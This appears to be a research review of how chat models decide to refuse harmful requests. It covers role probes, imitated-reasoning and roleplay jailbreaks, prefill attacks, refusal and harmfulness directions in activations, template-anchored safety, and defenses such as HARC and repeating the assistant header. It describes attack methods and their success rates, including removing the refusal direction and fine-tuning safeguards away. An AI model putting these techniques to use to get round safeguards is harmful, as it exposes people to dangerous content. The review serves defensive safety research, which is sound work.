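The text's effectiveness did not come from the quality of its argument. The text included a reason for complying, and the researchers tested whether it worked by persuasion by replacing plausible reasons with absurd ones that had no bearing on safety. The attack success rate was 63% with plausible reasons and 60% with absurd ones.

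They then instructed another language model to reword each passage in normal prose, preserving the content but removing the quirks of the target model's reasoning. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Both versions were in the user's turn and labeled as user text, so the label can't explain the difference.

The probes gave a matching result in gpt-oss-20b. The imitation averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, perhaps because the imitation exaggerated the style. After rewording, the imitation's reasoning score fell to 29%, and its user score was 63%.

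Refusal does depend on who appears to have written a text, and the model seems to judge that more by style than by label. This is good evidence against a simple version of the speaker hypothesis in which the model relies only on the label. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis itself, which is about the harmful text, because the harmful request in these experiments still came from the user and presumably still looked that way to the model. The model apparently took the decision to comply, not the request, as its own. This resembles the *ShallowDefend* experiment, in which researchers forced a decision at the start of the reply and the model tended to act on it.

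A direct test would be to write the same harmful passage in two styles, one like a user's and one like the model's, and keep the label and the task the same. If the model refused the user-style version far more often, the speaker hypothesis would have much stronger support.

### Did the rewording change only the style?

Rewording a whole paragraph changes many things at once, and some of them could raise refusals even if the model never attributed the text to anyone. The reworded version might read like an ordinary attempt to talk the model into something, which safety tuning teaches models to resist. It is also less like the text the model is about to write, which weakens continuation pressure.

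Ye and colleagues went some way towards answering this by changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Everything | 20% | 10% |

The phrase result is the most convincing because replacing two words lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points while leaving the argument intact. Sentence structure had a larger effect, but rewriting every sentence is also more likely to change something else. The paper reports these results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate was above 80% in the main experiment, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures.

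Continuation pressure remains a possible explanation, since a passage that looks like the model's reasoning and ends in a decision to comply makes compliance a likely continuation. This is hard to separate here from the explanation that the model treats the conclusion as settled, because that may be why it continues its own reasoning.

### How far to trust the probes

The paper's most striking result is that the reasoning score predicted success before the model wrote anything. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest. But half the attempts used the original passages and half used the reworded ones, and the two halves differed greatly in both score and success. Combining them would produce a steep rise in the success rate even if the score predicted nothing within either half. The agent experiment is better evidence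 because its analysis controlled for the role claimed in each framing.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe measures. Ye and colleagues changed the text and saw the probe's score and the model's behavior change together. They did not shift the activations towards the reasoning role while keeping the text fixed, which would test whether the pattern itself affects refusal. The probe also measures only the directions it learned in training. A model could represent the label accurately elsewhere in its activations without using it, which would require a different remedy from a model that no longer represented the label at all.

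The evidence also covers few models. The probes worked on four open models with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues say user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but reasoning was separable in fewer of them, and gpt-oss-20b was especially good for this purpose. The tomato conversation therefore comes from a favorable case. They also reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models by then mostly resisted imitated reasoning. They think those models had learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own, but still couldn't perceive roles correctly. The evidence for this is thin because nobody outside the companies can run probes on closed models.

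Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, later reused the method on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts in which outside text contained planted instructions, along with 1,000 harmless prompts. They measured how strongly the outside text registered as system text, then tested how well that score separated the planted instructions from the harmless prompts. The table uses the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

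| Model | Instructions the model followed | Instructions it did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Role confusion would predict the higher figures for instructions that the models followed, though the gap in Gemma is small. Another measure, of how far the model's attention moved away from the user's real task, did better on the instructions that worked, with 0.95 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma. So perceived role seems to be one factor in whether a planted instruction succeeds, but probably not the largest. Gupta and Tembey also point to studies in which probes for planted instructions relied on the text's length, position or source dataset. The matched copies that Ye and colleagues used for training protect against much of this, but only during training.

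### Recognizing its own writing

The probability a model assigns to each token it reads gives it evidence about authorship that a human reader lacks, because text the model wrote itself is mostly made of tokens it considered likely. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models behave differently when they continue their own text.

They measured this with entropy, which captures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

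$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is about 0.06.

Five chat models answered the same 20 harmless questions, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the difference can't be explained by one model's answers being more predictable for all of them. The result held when the researchers told all five models to write as pirates, so it doesn't depend on the usual assistant voice. The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

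For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers also put the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or outside any template. The model's own text lowered entropy in all three places, and the assistant label lowered it further. The version without chat training showed little difference between its own text and text from other sources.

OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has public versions from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the effect appeared.

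| Stage of training | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Little difference from other models' text | Little difference |
| After supervised training | Lower entropy than other models' text | Higher entropy |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

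Supervised training therefore made OLMo's recognition of its own text depend on the assistant role, and preference training removed that dependence. At the supervised stage, the sign of recognition disappears when OLMo's text is moved into the user's turn, but in the finished model it remains. This suggests why label-based tests might give different results for different models, although OLMo is only one model and another company's training could produce a different pattern.

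"Recognition" may overstate what the model is doing. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and when they strengthened it, the model's entropy rose. A model could become more confident on familiar text without representing anything about who wrote it. The researchers say they don't know how the model works out that a text is its own.

They also found a more explicit ability, which did not involve the surprise pattern. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening of its answer. When they replaced the model's stored information about the question with information from a question on another topic, they could make it report a prefill that had never happened or miss a real one. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the answer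 with what the question had led it to plan only when it needs to report.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation based on its own prefill experiments. It also notes that earlier tests of whether models can identify their own writing gave mixed results. Some models did better than chance, but one study found no consistent ability and concluded that models just picked the answer they considered best.

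In a prefill test, a supplied opening that differs from what the model would have written raises the model's entropy. A model that continues someone else's harmful opening is therefore not in quite the same state as one that wrote the opening itself. G. and Lindsey suggest that developers could use this difference to detect harmful prefills. But they asked no harmful questions and didn't measure refusal, so it is still unknown whether a model that detects an opening it didn't write is more likely to stop.

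### What kind of user seems to be asking

Researchers knew that refusal could depend on the user's apparent character before anyone had built role probes. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 requests, most of them harmful but written to look less so. The model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. The researchers then found patterns in its activations for user traits, such as selfishness or curiosity, and strengthened or weakened them. Weakening the selfishness pattern raised the rate to 52%.

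Describing the user in words had a more lopsided effect. Most descriptions of bad character made the model refuse more, but among the good traits only curiosity made it refuse significantly less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model gives less weight to self-praise. They also examined how the model represented the requests and found that some traits led it to interpret a dangerous question more charitably. A preliminary check on Gemma 7B gave similar results. Human raters agreed only moderately on which replies counted as harmful, so small differences between traits don't mean much.

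Apparent character, like apparent intent, is separate from the speaker hypothesis, because the user wrote the request in every condition. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think a model's decision to answer a dangerous question shouldn't depend on the user's attributes at all. This view is easier to accept for gender or religion than for a stated plan to hurt someone, which OpenAI's rules deliberately take into account. The problem may be shrinking for demographic traits. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. Some personas still led some models to refuse harmless tasks, but the effect got smaller as models became more capable, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated it.

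## Does a model recognise harm in text it is writing itself?

A model that continues a harmful reply may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and not refused. The reply looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A model that missed the harm has to learn to recognise it in its own text, while for one that detected it, detection has to lead to refusal.

Prefill tests record only what the model writes, so they can't distinguish these failures. Researchers have therefore looked for separate signs of harm and refusal in a model's activations, first in the user's request and more recently in the reply.

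### Finding a direction in the activations

The usual method compares averages. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the request. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad \mu_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i)$$

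Here $h(x_i)$ is the list of activations for the $i$-th of $N$ harmful requests, and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average of these lists for the harmless requests. Dividing the difference by its length gives $v$ a length of 1, so it records only a direction.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests give (5, 3) and (7, 1), which average (6, 2). Two harmless requests give (1, 0) and (3, −2), which average (2, −1). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.8, 0.6).

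A text's score along this direction is 0.8 times its first activation plus 0.6 times its second. The harmful average scores 6 and the harmless average scores 1. A new request with activations (5, 1) scores 4.6, which is closer to the harmful average.

Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. In the example, adding 5 times $v$ to the harmless average gives the harmful average. Subtracting 6 times $v$ from the harmful average leaves (1.2, −1.6), which scores zero.

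The method picks up every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including differences unrelated to harm. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace extracted directions from 39 saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with scores of about 0.9 or better, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even in versions with almost no training, which can't have had a concept of harm. When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, the scores for these early versions fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the directions had mostly been detecting particular words.

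A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises harm. Steering gives better evidence because it shows whether changing the activations changes what the model does.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024 by comparing models' activations on harmful and harmless requests at a template token that follows the request. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

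It was unclear what this direction represented. A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so comparing the two sets mixes the harm in a request with the model's decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones, and found that the result depended on the position at which the activations were measured.

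| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last template token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to other harmful requests | Closer to other requests it answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to other harmless requests | Closer to other requests it refused |

The model's activations at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, and a few tokens later they reflected whether the model would refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so these two are nearly perpendicular.

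Steering models along either direction made them refuse harmless requests. To show that the directions have different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not.

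The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. Adding that direction produced refusals in the ordinary test and an affirmative answer in this one, and both make sense if the model had come to treat the cake as dangerous. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a word of refusal. In another example, the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction again produced "No". The direction seems to make refusal words more likely whatever the question, so an unchanged "No" about the cake is little evidence of how the model judged it.

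A model can also detect harm in a request and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal hardly changed in models trained further to accept harmful requests. When they used the signal in Qwen2 as a detector, it correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that had been reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. All of these measurements come from the user's request, and none from a model's reply.

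### How template tokens affect the decision

Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful request when the template tokens that normally follow it, which include the assistant header, are missing. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens in six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They proposed that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens, and called this template-anchored safety alignment.

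Each layer has many attention heads that read from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers first paired harmful and harmless requests of the same length and measured which tokens the heads attended to at the last token before the reply. For harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

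Attention shows where a head reads from, but not whether the information matters. The researchers therefore replaced some of it. While a model processed a harmful request, they overwrote what its heads read from the template tokens with what they had read during the matching harmless request. In a separate run, they did the same for the tokens of the request. They measured the result with a score $m$, taken at the last token, for how strongly the model leaned towards complying:

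$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

If the harmful request normally scores −4, the harmless one scores +6 and the patched run scores +2, the replacement has closed 60% of the gap. Replacing template information in a few heads closed much of the gap. Replacing request information closed far less of it, and in most of the models a wide gap remained no matter how many heads the researchers changed.

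They also altered the template information while the models were writing full replies to a standard set of harmful requests. The models complied much more often, even though the requests were worded the same. This worked about as well as several purpose-built attacks, and it worked better than they did on the Llama 3 models.

These interventions show that the decision passes through the template tokens, but not that the model ignores the request's meaning, because those tokens come after the request and carry information about it. When the researchers replaced the request's information, the template tokens still held a summary of the original harmful request, which may be why the replacement had so little effect. Any model that summarises a request before answering might give a similar result. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated decision, such as which language to reply in, would show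 whether safety decisions depend on the template more than other decisions do.

The results support the position hypothesis and suggest why a model might miss harm that appears later in the reply. If the model combines evidence of harm mainly at the header, and the header occurs only once per reply, it has no comparable point at which to assess what it writes afterwards.

### Losing the harm signal before the reply starts

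A harm signal in the request is of little use if it doesn't reach the header. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured how much of the signal reaches the header when a request comes with roleplay instructions. Each harmful request was paired with a harmless one that matched it in topic, form and the kind of output requested. Differences in vocabulary are therefore less likely to explain the results than in studies that take their harmful and harmless requests from unrelated collections.

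They subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones, once without roleplay (giving a contrast $r$) and once with it (giving $\delta$). They then calculated how much of the original contrast was left:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

If $r$ is (4, 3) and $\delta$ is (2, −1), then $\rho$ = (8 − 3)/25 = 0.2, so a fifth of the original contrast remains. The researchers calculated $\rho$ separately for the tokens of the request and for the template tokens that introduce the reply.

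When roleplay led a model to stop refusing, the contrast was still strong at the request but much weaker at the start of the assistant's turn. It was also weaker there than when the model kept refusing despite the roleplay. This pattern appeared in three model families and on two sets of requests. The models still represented the harm in the request, but less of that information reached the start of the reply.

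To test whether the weakening mattered, Chowdhury and colleagues added the lost part of the contrast back at the template tokens, and the models refused again. This result alone is not decisive, because adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. They therefore also replaced the activations at those tokens with those from the same request without a particular part of the roleplay. This transfers what the model computed for that request instead of a general push towards refusing. They conclude that the changes at the start of the assistant's turn help cause the loss of refusal.

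In this study too, all the harmful text came from the user. The study clearly shows that a model can detect harm without refusing, but it can't show whether the same happens when the model writes the harmful text itself.

### Measuring harm in the reply

Chua and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Microsoft, extended the measurements to the reply. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and took the directions for the request from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For the reply, they averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens and compared three kinds of reply:

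$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the researchers then scaled each direction to length 1. They removed the refusal direction during generation to get harmful replies from models that would normally refuse.

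At layer 27 of Llama, the harmfulness directions from the request and the reply pointed roughly the same way, as did the two refusal directions. The harmfulness directions were nearly independent of the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four overlapped much more. In replies, harmfulness and refusal were less separate in Qwen than in Llama, with cosines of 0.69 and 0.27 respectively at layer 27. Three other model families also had distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in the reply, but the degree of separation in the request varied.

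The researchers then measured requests that had gotten harmful replies through three methods. The table gives the scores for Llama at layer 27.

| How the request was presented | Harm in the request | Refusal in the request | Harm in the reply | Refusal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | High | High | High | High |
| With a persona for the model | High | Low | High | High |
| In innocent-sounding words | Below zero | High | High | High |
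| As computer code | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate | Weak |

Harmful requests phrased in innocent-sounding words are the most informative. In Llama's activations, these requests had a lower harm score than ordinary harmless prompts, but the score was high once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it produces it, even when it failed to recognise that the request was harmful. The pattern is less clear in Qwen, where these requests already had a moderate to high harm score before the reply began.

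Saying that the model "recognises" harm may be too strong. A harmful reply contains harmful words, and the OLMo results show that a direction can detect words without representing the concept of harm. If replies to requests in code contained fewer harmful words, that could explain why their score was lower. The plots show each kind of reply at the token where its score peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are on average.

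The refusal scores are harder to explain. Requests phrased in innocent-sounding words scored high for refusal before the reply, but the models answered them anyway. The replies also scored high. Harmful replies should score low, because the refusal direction for replies contrasts refusals with harmful text. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the course of the reply, which would fit the position hypothesis. But the score may be a poor measure of any tendency to refuse, since it was high in replies that didn't refuse.

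Leong and colleagues found independent evidence that the harm signal extends into the reply. They took probes from the template tokens of Llama-3-8B and applied them, without retraining, to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. Probes from the middle layers were fairly accurate throughout. But they made the probe by reversing the sign of a compliance measure, and it came from the positions where Zhao and colleagues found that activations correlate with whether the model refuses. The probe may therefore detect a tendency to refuse as well as harm.

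The researchers then connected this signal to refusal by adding the same direction to the activations whenever the probe detected harm during a reply. They did not change the models' weights. Against one method of rewording requests, this cut the attack success rate from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama-3-8B. So these models had usable information about harm in their own replies, but it did not lead to refusal until the researchers connected the two.

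### Training harm and refusal to occur together

Chua and colleagues tried to build that connection into the model by training it. Their method, HARC, which stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, measures how closely the activations for each prompt align with the two directions. With $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as those cosines, the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

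where $m$ is a target. If the target were 0.5 and a prompt scored 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the harm term would be 0 and the refusal term 0.4, so training would raise the refusal score. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive score on either direction. The same rules apply to the average of the first 32 reply tokens. Two further terms train the model to write explicit refusals to harmful prompts and keep its predictions on harmless ones close to the original.

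The formula raises both scores on harmful text and lowers both on harmless text. Despite the method's name, it doesn't make either score depend on the other. The two directions do become more alike during training, partly because the researchers recalculate them every 200 steps as the model changes.

They tested the result against four ways of getting around refusal and had GPT-4o judge the replies. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same prompts and refusals without the new loss. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that each model refused.

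| Model | Training | Average attack success | Attack success, requests as code | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals only | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals only | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

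HARC cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Some other defenses had lower attack success rates, but they refused many more harmless questions. One cut Qwen's attack success to 1.9% but refused every harmless question in the test. With HARC, performance on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same.

The gains were much smaller for requests presented as code. The models showed little sign of recognising harm or refusing when they read those requests, so the training had little to strengthen. Linking detection to refusal helps little when detection fails, which is the practical reason to distinguish failing to detect harm from detecting it but not refusing.

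There is limited evidence that the harm signal in the reply caused the improvement. Versions of HARC that trained only on the request or only on the reply reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method did, though the full method refused fewer harmless questions. All four tests attacked the model through its prompts, and the researchers' threat model did not include prefills. A model with HARC might refuse more often because it detects more harm before it starts to write. Whether it would stop partway through a harmful opening that someone else supplied remains untested.

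Someone with access to the weights could also undo the training fairly easily, using about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the training's narrow effect on the activations.

### Repeating the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models recover from long harmful openings. They measured how quickly refusals disappear as the opening gets longer, and they also inserted a second assistant header partway through the reply.

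They first checked how much information about harm the header carried. They cut off replies from harmful and harmless conversations every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, and trained two probes to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. One probe read the activations at the last token of the reply, and the other at a header inserted after it. The header probes were more than 99.5% accurate across the open model families tested, and much more accurate than the last-token probes.

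Some of that advantage could arise because the inserted header is always the same, while the last token might be any word, so the header's activations vary for fewer unrelated reasons. To check this, the researchers inserted an ordinary line break instead, which is also always the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the line break gave a weaker signal than tokens from the header, among which the word "assistant" worked particularly well. The header therefore seems to have a special role in collecting evidence of harm, as Leong and colleagues' results suggest.

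This is compatible with the finding that harm is detectable in the reply's own tokens. Chua and colleagues averaged over 32 tokens and compared groups of replies. Zhang and colleagues had a harder test, because they had to classify each reply from a single token.

Like the role probes, a header probe can show that a model has information, but not that it uses it. To test the model's behavior, the researchers repeated the header and checked whether the model refused. Claude Sonnet 4 had mostly stopped refusing after 100 harmful tokens, but when the header was repeated after 500, it refused more than 95% of the time. Gemma-2-9B almost never refused after 500 tokens without an intervention. The table shows how often it refused with each of three interventions.

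| Test set | Header repeated | Model asked whether its reply was harmful | Probe on the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 79.2% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.6% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The middle column is the plainest evidence that a model can recognise harm in a reply under its own label, since it requires no access to the activations. But asking about harm may also make a model more likely to flag harmless content. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, asking about harm raised a false alarm 20.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for repeating the header. On seven ordinary benchmarks, repeating the header caused refusals in at most 0.6% of cases, so it doesn't make the model refuse everything.

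Detection and refusal differed most clearly in a small DeepSeek model with weaker safety tuning. Repeating the header brought back fewer refusals than in other models, although a probe on the same header still identified nearly all the harmful replies. Similarly, further training on harmful examples removed most of Gemma's refusals, but the probe still identified about 90% of harmful openings.

### What the second header says about the speaker

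In Llama's template, the inserted tokens close the assistant's turn and open a new one, so the harmful opening becomes an earlier assistant turn. Because that turn still has the assistant's label, the speaker hypothesis doesn't predict that refusal will return, but the position hypothesis predicts that it can. Refusal returned in Claude and several open models.

However, the user's harmful request was still in the conversation. A model that refuses harmful text only when the user wrote it could refuse that request at the new header, just as it would have at the beginning. The experiment shows that the start of a turn strongly affects refusal, but not whether the model is responding there to the user's request or to its own harmful text.

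There is some evidence that the model's own text contributes to its detection of harm. When Zhang and colleagues placed the header directly after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. The longer the reply before the header, the further apart the two sets of activations were. The prompt had not changed, so the extra information must have come from the reply. This counts against the idea that models don't assess text labelled as their own, though it concerns detection and not refusal.

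Another of their experiments comes closer to testing refusal. They used prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, let the model begin its reply, and repeated the header every 25 tokens. Repeating the header stopped more attacks than training the models to refuse partway through a reply did. When a model complies at the first header and refuses at a later one, the user message is the same both times, but at the later header the context also includes the model's own harmful text.

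Two other explanations are possible. Each repeated header gives the model another chance to refuse, so even a small probability of refusal at each one would add up, whether or not the reply made a difference. Some of these prompts also contain text that an attacker has tuned to influence the start of the reply, and its influence may fade as more text follows. Repeating the header after a harmless reply of the same length to the same prompt would control for both.

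A fresh header doesn't always restore refusal, either. In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, every reply began after a new header, but the share of safe replies still fell. The user's latest messages in those conversations had become more innocent-looking, whereas the requests in the prefill tests were openly harmful. The second header may therefore work largely by giving the model another chance to refuse the user's request, though the two studies also used different models.

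The cleanest test would put harmful assistant text after a harmless request and then repeat the header.

| User's request | Assistant's text | Speaker hypothesis | Content hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful | Harmless | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless | Harmful | Goes on | Refuses |
| Harmless | Harmless | Goes on | Goes on |

Under the position hypothesis, a model could refuse in any row, since each reply starts afresh. Zhang and colleagues' prefill experiments cover the top row, where the speaker and content hypotheses make the same prediction. In the third row, only the assistant's text is harmful, so if a model refused there, it would have to be responding to harm in text labelled as its own.

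## Does safety training affect what the model predicts a user will say?

If a user message breaks off partway and no assistant header follows, a chat model predicts the rest of the message. Safety tuning seldom trains this directly, because the loss on user tokens is usually masked. If tuning had only taught the model how to behave in the assistant's turn, its predictions for the user's turn should not favor harmless tasks over harmful ones.

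*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) found such a preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) then looked for it in open models and traced when it appears during training.

### A coin flip that stops before the result

In the test, a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do. For example, heads could mean calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails planning a terrorist attack. The user announces the flip, but the message stops just before the result, and nothing in it makes either side more likely.

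In one example from Marks and colleagues, heads led to the harmless task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages, the pretrained model that Claude was built on typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

Nguyen read the probabilities of heads and tails, $p_H$ and $p_T$, and rescaled them to add up to 1:

$$q = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_T}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P_i(\text{harmless}) - P_i(\text{harmful})\big)$$

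For item $i$, $P_i(\text{harmless})$ is $q$ if heads leads to the harmless task and $1-q$ if tails does. A bias of 0 means the model treats the coin as fair, and +1 means it always predicts the harmless task. In the Claude example, $q$ is 0.88/0.89, or about 0.99, so that item scores about +0.98.

A single item is weak evidence, because the model might just favor the word "heads" or whichever task comes first. Nguyen therefore paired each of 10 harmless tasks with each of 10 harmful ones and wrote each pair in four versions, for a total of 400 items. The table shows how this works for an invented model that starts at 50% and adds 10 percentage points to heads, 5 to the outcome that leads to the first task, and 20 to the outcome that leads to the harmless task.

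| First task | Harmless task if | Probability of heads | Probability of harmless task | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Heads | 85% | 85% | +0.70 |
| Harmless | Tails | 35% | 65% | +0.30 |
| Harmful | Heads | 75% | 75% | +0.50 |
| Harmful | Tails | 45% | 55% | +0.10 |

The average is +0.40, which comes entirely from the 20 points for the harmless task. The other two habits cancel out.

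The four versions don't control for differences between the tasks themselves. The harmless tasks are mostly puzzles, lessons and study plans, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject and tone as well as in harm. A useful control would pair two harmless tasks, one of which the model tends to choose over the other, to show whether the bias is about harm or about preferred tasks in general. The 400 items also reuse the same 20 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 400 independent items would, and Nguyen's error bars account for this.

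### Results by model and size

Nguyen compared the pretrained and chat versions of 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The pretrained versions had almost no bias, except for a mild one in Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. Most of the chat versions favored the harmless task, and the largest did so by almost the same margin as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

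| Chat model | Bias | Average probability of the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |

Nguyen reports that the bias grows with model size within each family, except in Gemma 3 4B, which had a slightly negative bias that remains unexplained. Qwen is also a partial exception, since its 14-billion-parameter model had a larger bias than its 32-billion-parameter one. The bias also varies between families, as Qwen 2.5 7B had three times the bias of the slightly larger Llama.

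Nguyen ran the test both as plain text and inside the chat template, with the user's turn left open. Neither format consistently gave a larger bias, so the template's special tokens can't be the cause.

### When the bias appears in training

OLMo 3 has two lines, a chat line called Instruct and a reasoning line called Think, and Nguyen tested both at each stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias was about +0.10 after pretraining and did not rise during supervised training. It rose to about +0.40 during preference training. G. and Lindsey found that OLMo's recognition of its own text spread beyond the assistant role at this same stage. Reinforcement learning then left the bias unchanged in plain text and raised it further in the chat format. The Think model went through the same kinds of training, but its bias stayed near the starting value throughout.

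Nguyen suggests that the Instruct and Think lines differ because their preference data compares different things. The Instruct data ranks chat replies, which teaches the model how an assistant should behave, while the Think data contrasts strong and weak reasoning.

However, the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows that the two datasets overlap more than this suggests. About 10% of the Instruct preference prompts came from safety datasets, as did about 6% (nearly 12,000) of the Think prompts. Both sets also contain many pairs in which the better reply came from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a small Qwen model. The Instruct set adds pairs ranked by a GPT model and conversations with several turns. Any of these differences could explain the result, because Nguyen used the released models and did not train versions that differed in only one respect.

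Preference training may also have strengthened a tendency already present in the pretrained model. Nguyen used the logit lens, which applies each model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers to estimate roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the pretrained OLMo model, the bias reached +0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the layers, but the last layers reduced it to +0.10. Supervised training largely removed this internal bias. After preference training, it peaked at about +0.60, and most of it remained in the output.

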